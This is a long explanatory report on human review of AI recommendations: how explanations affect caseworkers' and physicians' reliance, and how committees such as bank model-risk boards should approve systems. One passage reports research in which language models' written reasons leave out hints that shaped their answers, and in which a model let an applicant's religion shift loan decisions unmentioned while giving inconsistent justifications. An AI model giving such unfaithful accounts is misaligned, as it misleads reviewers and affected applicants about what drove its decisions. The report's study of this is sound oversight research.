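*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators saw either limited or rich information about applicants, with or without the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing the rationale hardly increased disagreement, but it helped evaluators notice when the algorithm's reasons were inconsistent and override it in the right cases. They wrongly rejected fewer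 good borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones. Too much disagreement, however, made decisions worse. The university's article credits the improvement to encouraging loan officers to question the AI, but the experiment varied the information they saw, not how much they were encouraged.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment with an Asian microloan company, likewise found that evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and machine explanations. The two papers share researchers, so they are not fully independent evidence. More information doesn't always help. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

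A caseworker who still can't decide needs an option besides approving and overriding. If sending the claim to a specialist means filling in a long form and missing her daily target, she will probably approve the recommendation. Escalation should take about as much effort as approval and shouldn't count against her. One button should send the whole file to a named colleague and stop the clock on the claim. The agency also needs staff to receive these claims. The breast screening paper cites a trial in which replacing the second of two radiologists with AI halved the number of independent readings and maintained cancer detection, but increased the number of cases sent to arbitration (a further decision after a disagreement) by 38%.

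### When the extra time is worth it

Agencies usually buy AI systems to save time, and a caseworker who works out every claim before seeing the recommendation saves very little. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, states that too much disruption can also increase mental load and reduce performance. These are good reasons not to use a forcing design for routine claims.

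Where mistakes are expensive, a small improvement in accuracy can justify the delay. In the earlier example, a review of 21.6 minutes cost £30 and a wrong decision cost £2,000. If judging first adds four minutes, it costs about £5.60 more per claim. It pays for itself if it prevents one extra wrong decision in about 360 claims. But the same six reviewers could then review only about 1,690 claims a month instead of 2,000, so the agency would have to hire more staff or let the machine decide some claims alone.

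The caseworkers in the earlier example catch half of the machine's errors and wrongly override 3% of its correct outputs. If judging first raised these shares to 70% and 5%, it would lower the final error rate from 12.4% to 10% when the machine is wrong in 20% of claims, but raise it from about 5.4% to 6.3% when the machine is wrong in 5%. With these figures, judging first would reduce errors only when the machine is wrong in more than about 9% of claims.

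The agency should therefore reserve the design for claims where the machine is often wrong and the harm is serious, such as recommended refusals with conflicting income records. It could also have caseworkers judge a small share of routine claims unaided to maintain their skills. In both cases, the AI can still save time by collecting the documents before the caseworker begins. AI can also save time elsewhere in the process. The breast screening paper cites an evaluation in which using AI as one of the independent readers cut the total number of human readings by 41%, even though arbitration rose by 11%.

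The agency can get the real figures only by running a test with its own caseworkers. The test should measure how many errors they catch, how many correct outputs they overturn and how long they take. The agency should repeat it after a few months, because caseworkers may start to click through a question without thinking, even if it made them think in the first week.

### Consulting the people affected

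A claimant has more to lose than the caseworker who uses the screen. Under ISO 9241-210, designers identify other groups with a stake in a system as well as its users, and designing with reviewers does not replace consulting those groups. In the workshops on marking, participants added encouraging comments and smileys for the students. No one took part as a student whose work the AI had marked, so the workshops could not show whether students would prefer smileys or a simple way to contest a mark.

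Reviewers and claimants may want different things. A caseworker might welcome a system that automatically requests six months of payslips for every conflicting record, because all the evidence would arrive at once. A claimant with three employers might not collect them all by the deadline and could lose the support. Testing the request letter with claimants would reveal this, and the agency could then ask for only the payslip it needs.

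Consultation should also cover decisions that come before screen design, such as what data the agency may use, how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful award, and whether it should use AI for these claims at all. Caseworkers can advise on these questions but can't answer them on claimants' behalf. The agency needs to ask claimants before it signs a supplier contract, while their answers can still change its plans, and should publish what it changed as a result.

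## Explanations given to the reviewer

The caseworker in the benefits agency sees a one-line explanation with each recommended refusal, such as that recorded earnings are above the limit. Other kinds of explanation would give her different information and could change how much she trusts the recommendation. A loan application shows the range of explanations better, because a lender's model usually weighs several pieces of data. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 30%, compared with an average of 12% for all applicants, and recommends refusal.

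| Kind of explanation | What the loan officer might see | What she learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | Arrears +10 points, debt ratio +11, job tenure −3 | Which data moved the estimate, and by how much | Whether the data are right |
| Counterfactual | "Approved if debt were £2,000 lower" | How close the case is to the cut-off | Whether paying off the debt would make default less likely |
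| Similar past cases | Five earlier borrowers with similar data, two of whom defaulted | How comparable loans turned out | Whether this applicant differs in a way nobody recorded |
| Confidence | "85% confident" | How often such recommendations are right, if the model is calibrated | Why the model recommended refusal |
| Written reasons or citations | A paragraph on affordability, with a link to a bank statement | An argument, and perhaps a source to check | Whether the argument reflects what drove the output |

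A counterfactual describes a change to the data that would reverse the recommendation, so it can show a reviewer which data to check. But most cases have several counterfactuals, and the reviewer sees only the one the software selects. For example, a loan officer might see that a rejected application would be approved with £1,000 less debt and one fewer missed payment, but not see other changes that would also reverse the recommendation.

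The software selects similar past cases by comparing the data it has on each claim. If that data left out the back pay, the housing claim would match ordinary refusals, and the caseworker would see a list of earlier claims that seemed to confirm the mistake.

### How feature contributions divide up a score

A feature is a piece of data that a model uses, such as an applicant's arrears. The usual way to calculate each feature's contribution is based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount the player adds, across every order in which the players could join the team. For the loan, the features are the players, and the amount to divide is the 18-point difference between the average estimate and this applicant's.

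Suppose the model starts with no information about the applicant and estimates 12%. Adding the arrears first raises the estimate to 18%, a gain of 6 points. Adding the debt ratio first raises it to 19%, and adding the arrears after that takes it to 33%, a gain of 14. The arrears add more the second time because this model predicts a particularly high risk for people who have both problems. The arrears come before the debt ratio in half of the possible orders, so their contribution is the average of 6 and 14, which is 10 points. The debt ratio adds either 7 or 15, an average of 11. Long job tenure takes off 3 points whenever it enters. The contributions then add up to the estimate:

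12 + 10 + 11 − 3 = 30.

In general, the contribution of feature *i* is the average, over all orders, of

*v*(*P* and *i*) − *v*(*P*),

where *P* is the set of features that come before *i*, and *v* is the model's average prediction when it has only those features. A model with 20 features has more than a million possible sets, so programs such as SHAP normally take shortcuts. They also have to fill in the missing features, usually with values from other applicants, which makes the result depend on the comparison group. Among applicants who all had arrears, this applicant's arrears would contribute little.

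A loan officer can easily read too much into these numbers. In this example, the model would estimate 16% from the debt ratio and job tenure alone, so leaving out the arrears would lower the 30% estimate by 14 points, not by the 10 points attributed to them. The officer also cannot conclude from the 10 points that arrears cause default. An illness unknown to the lender might cause both, in which case clearing the arrears would improve the applicant's score without making the loan much safer.

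The calculation also takes the data as given. Arrears that belong to someone else with the same name still contribute 10 points. In the housing claim, the recorded earnings of €1,400 would contribute just as much to the refusal if €500 of that were back pay.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided without the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide a case, see the AI's advice and then decide again. They calculate two rates:

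- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she took the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

Both rates should be as close to 100% as possible. A reviewer who accepts all the AI's advice scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and one who ignores the AI scores the reverse. Neither rate counts cases in which the advice matches the reviewer's first answer, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. Relative self-reliance is therefore narrower than *d*, the share of machine errors that a reviewer catches, because *d* also counts errors she would have made herself.

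Schemmer and colleagues tested feature contributions with 200 people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The highlights helped people accept good advice, raising relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%. They did not clearly make people more vulnerable to bad advice, since relative self-reliance was 72% without them and 69% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Final accuracy was still only about 56%, on cases the researchers had selected so that the AI was wrong half the time.

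Other kinds of explanation have had less favourable results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people took more correct advice when they saw similar examples than when they saw feature contributions alone, but their relative self-reliance was between 1% and 25% lower than with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was wrong, however, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a clear difference. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise average appropriate reliance.

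### Physicians and citations

Citations seem to offer more protection than highlighted words, because a reviewer can read the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians and CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines and a textbook before a language model answers. Each physician was given 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They answered each question unaided, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

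Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues then compared decisions where the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer with decisions where she thought none did.

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Took correct advice after a wrong first answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
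| Resisted wrong advice after a right first answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians who judged CORA's citations supportive took up correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% for the others, and resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, compared with 92%. These differences don't show the effect of providing citations, because every physician saw them. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to judge its citations supportive. The figures for resistance come from just 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues describe them as imprecise and observational. Some of the overall improvement could have come from thinking about the question a second time, because no group reconsidered it without CORA.

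Trusting an answer with a supportive citation was reasonable on average, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 decisions in the right-hand column. Over the whole table, the physicians' final answers were right in 141 of 219 decisions, and would have been right in 171 if they had always taken CORA's advice. They failed to take correct advice 61 times and gave up a right answer 17 times.

Those 17 cases still deserve separate attention, because catching the machine's errors is one of the main reasons for having a reviewer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct. Similarly, in the housing claim, an AI system might recommend refusal and cite the rule that sets the limit at €1,200. The citation would be genuine and relevant, but it would not show that the man's €1,400 was regular pay.

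Researchers had seen explanations accompany harmful advice before language models were widely used. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five experts had rated each drug as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. The clinicians averaged 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with simulated AI recommendations, but would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation.

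Wrong recommendations lowered clinicians' average score to 0.299. When an explanation listed the parts of the patient's history behind a wrong recommendation, the average was 0.262, significantly below what clinicians scored on their own. The study did not establish that this explanation was worse than none, because clinicians averaged 0.298 when given wrong recommendations without any explanation, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model. A caseworker who uses the same system every day can learn this if someone tells her how her decisions turn out.

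### Evidence without a verdict

The physicians saw CORA's answer and its evidence together. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated the two. They asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had searched the web, chosen quotations, written its reasoning and given a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers compared nine versions of this help with no help, using different workers for each. Their main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence, the type that a deployer would send to a person.

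Workers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and no other version produced a significant improvement. Splitting the results by whether the assistant's verdict was right helps explain why. The search results and quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with them and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

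Jain and colleagues also showed some workers two sets of arguments for opposite verdicts. This avoided over-reliance but did not help when the assistant was right, possibly because workers ignored it. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions, so luck may have contributed to the best one's four-point gain.

In a later round, the workers had more practice and had become more accurate without help. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. Deployers need to test explanations again once their reviewers have experience, because help designed for new caseworkers may make experienced ones less accurate.

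The two studies are compatible, although they differ in task and participants. Physicians who saw an answer first may have read the citations as support for it, while workers who saw only quotations had to form a view from them. For the housing claim, this suggests showing the caseworker the payroll record and payslip before the recommended refusal. This would serve the same purpose as having her judge the claim first, and she would have the relevant documents when she did.

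### When checking is easier than doing the task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general account of these mixed results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their example is a maze, where a person may have to try many routes to find out whether there is a way through. If the AI draws a route, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. She catches the AI's mistakes without solving the maze herself, so together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

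Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people with AI explanations did not outperform both the people and the AI working alone. In three they did, but they also did so without explanations. In the remaining five, the explanation appeared to make the difference, and Fok and Weld classify all five as cases where it let people check the answer. The pattern is striking, but they classified the results themselves, after the results were public. The five tasks were also mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, unlike much office work.

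The five maze experiments mentioned earlier give the argument firmer support because the researchers varied the effort of checking directly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats reliance as a choice between the effort of checking and the risk of being wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but not on easy ones, because following the drawn route through a hard maze took much less effort than solving it. Clearer explanations reduced over-reliance further. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for correct ones.

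Suppose a caseworker needs 20 minutes to work out a claim herself. If checking a page of AI reasoning against the file takes 18 minutes, she gains little and may just accept the recommendation. A payslip shown beside the recommendation is much quicker to check. In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence.

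Reviewers cannot verify some answers at the time of the decision. No document can show the loan officer that an applicant will default next year. She can only check the data behind the estimate, such as whether the arrears are his and whether the debt figure includes a loan he has repaid. Feature contributions can help by showing which records to check first, especially if each one links to its source, but they cannot show whether the model weighted those records correctly.

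An explanation can also support one answer better than the other. A drawn route proves that a maze has a way through, but a route that crosses a wall does not prove that no way through exists. Similarly, a payslip can show that a man received back pay, whereas "no evidence of hardship" may mean only that nobody asked him. The agency should expect caseworkers to need more time for refusals that depend on something missing from the file.

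### Whether written reasons reflect what drove the output

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output. Feature contributions are calculated from the model's behaviour, even if they simplify it. A language model's written reasons, however, are more text from the same model, and they can be sensible and well written without mentioning the information that changed the answer.

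In 2025, Anthropic tested whether the reasoning that language models write out before answering includes what influenced the answer. The researchers slipped hints about the answers into questions for two models. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to figures cited in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

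Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers publish the trained weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint, such as a suggestion that the user preferred a particular answer. The models acknowledged influential hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A reviewer who sees only the final answer could therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain because the choice of scoring method could move the overall rate by almost 13 percentage points. A planted hint in an exam question also differs from anything a caseworker is likely to see in a claim.

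In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models pairs of applications for jobs, loans and university places. The applications in each pair differed in one detail, and the researchers looked for details that changed decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. One loan test, based on 2,500 synthetic applications, varied a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, religion appeared among its stated reasons only 12.4% of the time.

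The model gave conflicting explanations for two loan applications with identical finances. In the refusal, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle, while in the approval it described the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. A loan officer who reviewed either explanation alone would probably find it reasonable. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares the two, which a deployer can do by running test applications with one detail changed.

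The applications were synthetic and the effects were small, so the study doesn't show how often this happens to real borrowers. The pattern also varied by model and type of decision. In the hiring test, for example, several models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans. The results do show that written reasons cannot rule out discrimination, even when each reason makes sense.

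Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to individual decisions, because the reviewer needs to know whether the answer is right. This holds for the housing claim. If the caseworker confirms from the payslip that the man's regular pay was €900, it makes no difference to her decision why the system recommended refusal. The argument is less convincing for loans and job applications, where the officer cannot verify the prediction. She has to judge the recommendation partly by the reasons it gives, which may leave out the detail that decided the case.

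The applicant may also receive the same reasons as the reviewer. Where the Dun & Bradstreet judgment applies, the company must explain to the applicant the method it actually used. If a lender copies a language model's explanation into a refusal letter, the explanation may read well but misdescribe how the model reached its decision, and the applicant would then contest the wrong point.

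## Explaining findings to committees

A committee has to decide whether the organisation should rely on thousands of a system's recommendations, and on what terms, whereas a caseworker judges one recommendation at a time. An explanation of a single case gives committee members little information about how often the system is wrong, who bears the consequences of its errors or what else the organisation could do.

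| Body | What it decides | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bank model risk committee | Whether the bank may use a model, and within what limits | Independent test results, weaknesses, the cost of failure |
| Company AI board | Whether a project fits the law and company policy | Who is affected, who is accountable, what the alternatives are |
| Hospital AI or safety group | Whether a tool is safe for patients, and when to suspend it | Clinical need, regulatory approval, results on the hospital's own patients |
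| Public ethics board | Whether a use is acceptable | Harm to each group, views of those affected, routes of appeal |
| Procurement board | Whether to buy a system, and on what terms | Results on the agency's own cases, rights to test the system and leave the contract |
| Auditors | Whether staff followed the process and whether it works | Records and the evidence behind each approval |
| Legislative committee | Whether officials and ministers acted properly | Who decided what, when and on whose advice |

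*Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) proposes that a hospital's committee first ask whether there is a clear clinical or operational need for a tool, then check its regulatory approval, security and fit with the hospital's other systems. In the paper's example of a tool that predicts how long patients will stay, named clinical owners can stop its use if it behaves abnormally.

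Bodies with similar names can have very different powers. The software company SAP has both an internal ethics committee and an external AI ethics advisory board, according to *SCOR* (2025), a paper on corporate AI governance. An advisory board can usually only make recommendations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level oversight of risk in the safety frameworks of three of 12 AI developers. One of the three, Anthropic, had no dedicated risk committee. Those boards oversee the release of powerful models, not the handling of benefit claims, but a committee at an organization that deploys AI also needs to know whether it can stop a project or only comment on it.

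### How a bank approves a model

Bank supervisors have set out the approval process in unusual detail. The main UK document is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its principles apply to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. They cover any model that informs a business decision, including AI models and models from outside suppliers. Under them, a model would typically go through these steps:

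1. Developers state the model's purpose, test it and record its assumptions and limits.
2. Validators give an opinion on whether it is sound for that use. They take no part in development and have no stake in the approval.
3. A committee or named individual approves the model, restricts it or turns it down.
4. The bank records the intended and actual use, the validators' findings and any outstanding repairs in an inventory of its models.
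5. The model's owner checks its performance against limits that the board has approved, and internal auditors check whether the whole process works.

The PRA expects the board of directors to challenge the outputs of the most important models. Directors can do this without following the mathematics, but they should understand what these models can and cannot do, the conditions in which the models should perform acceptably, the possible effect of poor performance, and the bank's plan if performance deteriorates.

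In April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about changes. Validation generally comes before a model is first used. If a bank urgently needs to start sooner, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider controls such as restricting the model's use.

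The American guidance is weaker than a committee might think from reading only its principles. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on breaches of the law or unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, leaving banks to choose suitable controls for them. A bulletin from another of the supervisors, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of both. The UK principles, by contrast, apply regardless of technology.

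The PRA discussed AI models with 21 firms in October 2025. In its slides for the meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA warned that common techniques for ranking a model's features are likely to mislead. They assume that the features are unrelated, whereas a borrower's income, rent and debts usually move together. In a comparison with a known true order, some results ranked the 35th feature second. A committee that asks what drives a model may therefore get a clear chart with the wrong answer. Error rates are a safer starting point, because the analyst can calculate them by comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes.

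The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms at later meetings supported the PRA's approach and thought it left them room to innovate. This is evidence that banks can work with the principles, but not that the principles improve their committees' decisions.

### From the analyst's table to a choice

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a tool that looks for errors in claims, such as earnings that a claimant has left out or entered twice. A caseworker checks each claim the tool flags. The agency's analyst runs the tool on 10,000 past claims, a typical month's worth. The agency already knows which of them contain errors.

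| | Claim contains an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 760 | 1,110 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 8,740 | 8,890 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The analyst could truthfully report that the tool is 91% accurate, finds 70% of the errors, or flags only 8% of correct claims. She could also report that 68% of the claims it flags contain no errors, so about two in three of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

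Accuracy is the least useful of these figures. A tool that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate, because 95% of the claims are correct. Caseworkers and claimants most need the 68% figure, because it means that a flag is more likely to be false than true.

False flags outnumber true ones because there are so many more correct claims to begin with. Let *b* be the share of all claims that contain errors, *t* the share of those that the tool flags, and *u* the share of correct claims that it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

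*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*u*).

If 5% of claims contain errors, and the tool flags 70% of those claims and 8% of the correct ones, then 32% of the flagged claims contain errors. If the supplier had tested the same tool on a sample in which half of the claims contained errors, the figure would have been 90%. A committee should ask what mix of cases was used to produce any figure in a sales presentation.

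The tool could still be worth having. If caseworkers picked 1,110 claims at random, they would find about 55 errors instead of 350. The committee has to decide whether finding the extra errors justifies examining 760 correct claims, and what happens to those claimants during the review. If the agency stops payments for a three-week review, they will go without support for a total of 2,280 weeks. If it keeps paying, most of them might only have to send in a payslip.

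The analyst can also show what a different setting would do. For example, a stricter setting might flag 250 claims with errors and 300 correct claims, while the original setting flags 100 more claims with errors and 460 more correct ones. A committee member with no statistical training can form a view on whether catching the extra errors is worth flagging the extra correct claims.

The totals may also hide a difference between groups, for example between people with steady earnings and those whose earnings vary from month to month.

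| Earnings | Claims | Errors flagged | Correct claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8,000 | 280 of 400 (70%) | 380 of 7,600 (5%) | 58% |
| Irregular | 2,000 | 70 of 100 (70%) | 380 of 1,900 (20%) | 84% |

The tool is four times as likely to flag a correct claim from someone with irregular earnings as a correct claim from anyone else. A paper that gave only the share of errors found would suggest equal treatment, because that share is the same for both groups. If the agency stops using the tool on claims from people with irregular earnings, the number of correct claims flagged falls from 760 to 380, but the number of errors found also falls, from 350 to 280.

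### The paper, the questions and the conditions

*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, starts with a charter for each use. The charter states the intended outcomes, measurable conditions for accepting the system, the people affected, the accountable owners and the limits on what the system may do. It also names a credible alternative, such as conventional automation or a service delivered by people. This matters because a tool can look good to a committee that has nothing to compare it with. For the claims tool, a sound paper could look like this:

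| Part of the paper | Content for the claims tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find possible errors for a caseworker to check. The tool does not accuse anyone of fraud or stop payments. |
| Alternatives | Random checks, a fixed rule for conflicting income records, or a clearer claim form |
| Errors by group | Both tables above, in numbers of people as well as percentages |
| Limits | The test used last year's claims, and the payroll feed does not separate back pay |
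| Reviewers' role | A caseworker checks every flagged claim against payslips, which takes 20 minutes a claim and 370 hours a month |
| Conditions for stopping | The results that would lead the agency to switch the tool off, and who would do it |

The paper should also report the combined results of the tool and the caseworkers. If caseworkers in a trial confirmed 90% of the real errors the tool flags and wrongly cut support in 5% of the correct claims, the agency would correct 315 errors a month and wrongly cut support for 38 people. Members can't work out either number from an assurance that a caseworker makes the final decision.

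Members might first ask how the agency knows which past claims were correct. If caseworkers had looked closely only at suspicious claims, the figure of 150 missed errors would be too low. Members could also ask why irregular earnings cause so many false flags, and what work the caseworkers will drop to free up 370 hours. They should also ask whether anyone outside the project has checked the figures.

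The committee could then approve the tool for six months, and only for people with steady earnings, provided payments continue during review. It could require the agency to suspend the tool if more than 70% of flagged claims turn out to be correct in any month, compared with 58% in the test. One named manager should be able to suspend it without waiting for the next meeting. The PRA suggests similar measures for banks, including clear numerical triggers for rechecking a model and a fallback model that the bank has approved in advance.

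The record should include the figures members saw, the options they rejected, any disagreement and the exact conditions of approval. "Approved subject to monitoring" would be of little use six months later. Suppose the share of flagged claims that are correct has reached 75% by then. The project's manager may rightly point out that the tool still finds errors, but the committee has already agreed that 75% is too high, so the tool stays off until members have considered the new results.

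### Model cards, impact assessments and assurance cases

Committees often receive standard documents, such as model cards, along with the paper. A model card is a short description of a model, usually by its developer, that covers its intended uses, test results and known limits. A procurement board can use model cards to rule out products that nobody has tested for the purpose. But the card doesn't cover the agency's use of the model, including whether the payroll feed is reliable and whether caseworkers will have time to check the flags. Its test results may also come from a very different mix of cases.

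An impact assessment covers who could gain or lose from a system. *AI-GRACE* extends it beyond the organisation sponsoring the project to clients, employees and society. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of governance frameworks, credits Canada with pioneering these assessments for public-sector AI. In Canada, the result determines whether a person must make the final decision. This gives a department a reason to take the form seriously, but also a reason to describe the possible harm as minor or easy to reverse. A committee should see the evidence behind the answers as well as the score.

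An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Its author breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, the agency might claim that no one will lose support because of a false flag. This could rest on three smaller claims: payments continue during review, caseworkers recognise false flags, and claimants can appeal before any cut takes effect. The trial contradicts the second claim, since caseworkers wrongly cut support in 5% of correct claims. The agency would have to add a second check or admit that some people will lose support.

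The author can still leave out an awkward point. The agency's argument doesn't mention people who are frightened by a letter about an error and withdraw a valid claim. Someone with no stake in the project should look for such omissions before the committee meets.

All three documents also depend on people filling them in correctly. The PRA found that some banks' policies classed AI models as at least medium complexity, while their inventories listed them as low complexity. A committee that relied on such an inventory would give those models less scrutiny than the bank's policy required.

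### What happens when specialists explain models

Researchers have known for some time that a technically correct explanation may not suit its audience. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Kuiper and colleagues in which people at banks and supervisory bodies judged AI partly by how it fitted their organisation's processes and oversight. Evite and colleagues also conducted 20 interviews with finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025.

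One interviewee had built a credit model from unusual data such as app logins and cash machine use. The interviewee's charts of feature contributions confused the business team, which was used to the coefficients of simpler statistical models. The interviewee then sorted the features by hand according to whether their relationship with the outcome was linear, inverse or complex. Evite and colleagues call this a "translation layer". It gave the team something to discuss, although a label such as "inverse" does not show how large an effect is.

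Another interviewee used a language model to put feature contributions into plainer words. A third stressed that such text needs constant manual checks for accuracy. Evite and colleagues contrast these difficulties with a 2025 study in which the same type of explanation increased finance managers' trust. The findings may be compatible, since people can trust a chart without being able to say what it means.

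The interviewees came through the researchers' contacts and were mostly European, so the study can't show how common these problems are. It does suggest that translation is a separate job that takes time and skill. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), an experiment in which developers wrote explanations for the users of an AI system, suggests that a written rule can't replace that time and skill. The developers were given a policy that required clear and accessible explanations, but in the researchers' own judgement, almost all of the results were incomprehensible to the intended users. Many read like internal notes for other machine learning experts, a problem also familiar from technical presentations to boards.

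Neither study measured whether a clearer explanation led a committee to a better decision. An organisation could test this fairly cheaply by giving several groups of experienced members a paper on the same system, one built on seriously flawed data. Some groups would get feature charts, others would get counts of people and a choice of options, and the organisation would record how many groups found the flaw. It would also need to repeat the test with a sound system, because an explanation that led members to reject everything would be no improvement.

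The mixed results with individual reviewers are a reason to run the test before spending much on explanations. Committees could do better than individuals because members can question the analyst and each other, or worse if everyone assumes somebody else has understood the figures.

### How committees come to approve the wrong thing

A finding can lose its meaning in a few steps without anyone lying. Suppose the analyst writes that 760 of the 1,110 flagged claims are correct, and that people with irregular earnings are over-represented among them. The project manager shortens this to "91% accurate, with some variation between groups". The covering note for the board then describes "a highly accurate tool, with a caseworker making every final decision". A board member reading the note would have no reason to ask about irregular earnings. The simplest protection is to keep the analyst's table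 of counts in every version and have her attend the meeting.

It also matters who writes the paper for the committee. A sponsor who has spent a year on a project knows it best, but has the most to lose from a refusal. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials at different German agencies. Some described "self-censorship", or cutting back projects before showing them to review teams such as those for data protection and security. This may sometimes mean that oversight is working, if officials drop a risky feature because they expect a refusal, but it also means that the reviewing team never sees the options the project rejected.

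The officials often described the relationship between project and compliance teams as adversarial. Compliance teams became involved at fixed events, such as a new project or a new use of data, and could demand lengthy changes to well-advanced plans. Governance generally did not continue after they had approved a system. Officials who had worked in mixed steering groups, with compliance experts helping to manage the project, reported smoother approval and more success.

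An expert who is involved early and helps to design a system is no longer an independent judge of it. Banks deal with this problem by keeping validators out of development. A public agency could do something similar by having one data protection officer advise the project and another assess the result.

Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six people in German government, and only one knew of an AI-specific body with formal authority in their organisation. By contrast, data protection and security staff could veto projects. An AI board without formal authority may have to persuade somebody else to act when it finds a serious problem. Six people can't represent German government, however, and all six came through a course that one of the researchers coordinated.

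### The advisers on England's 2020 exam grades

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, is a well-documented public example. In March 2020, ministers cancelled the summer exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for each student instead, and Ofqual used a statistical model to make grades consistent between schools. Ofqual had a board and an external advisory group, and it had a duty to follow the Education Secretary's direction.

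The Royal Statistical Society welcomed the formation of a technical advisory group but objected that Ofqual announced the group and its members only after its main consultation. The society also thought the group had too few independent members, by which it meant people who had not worked for an exam regulator and were not government employees.

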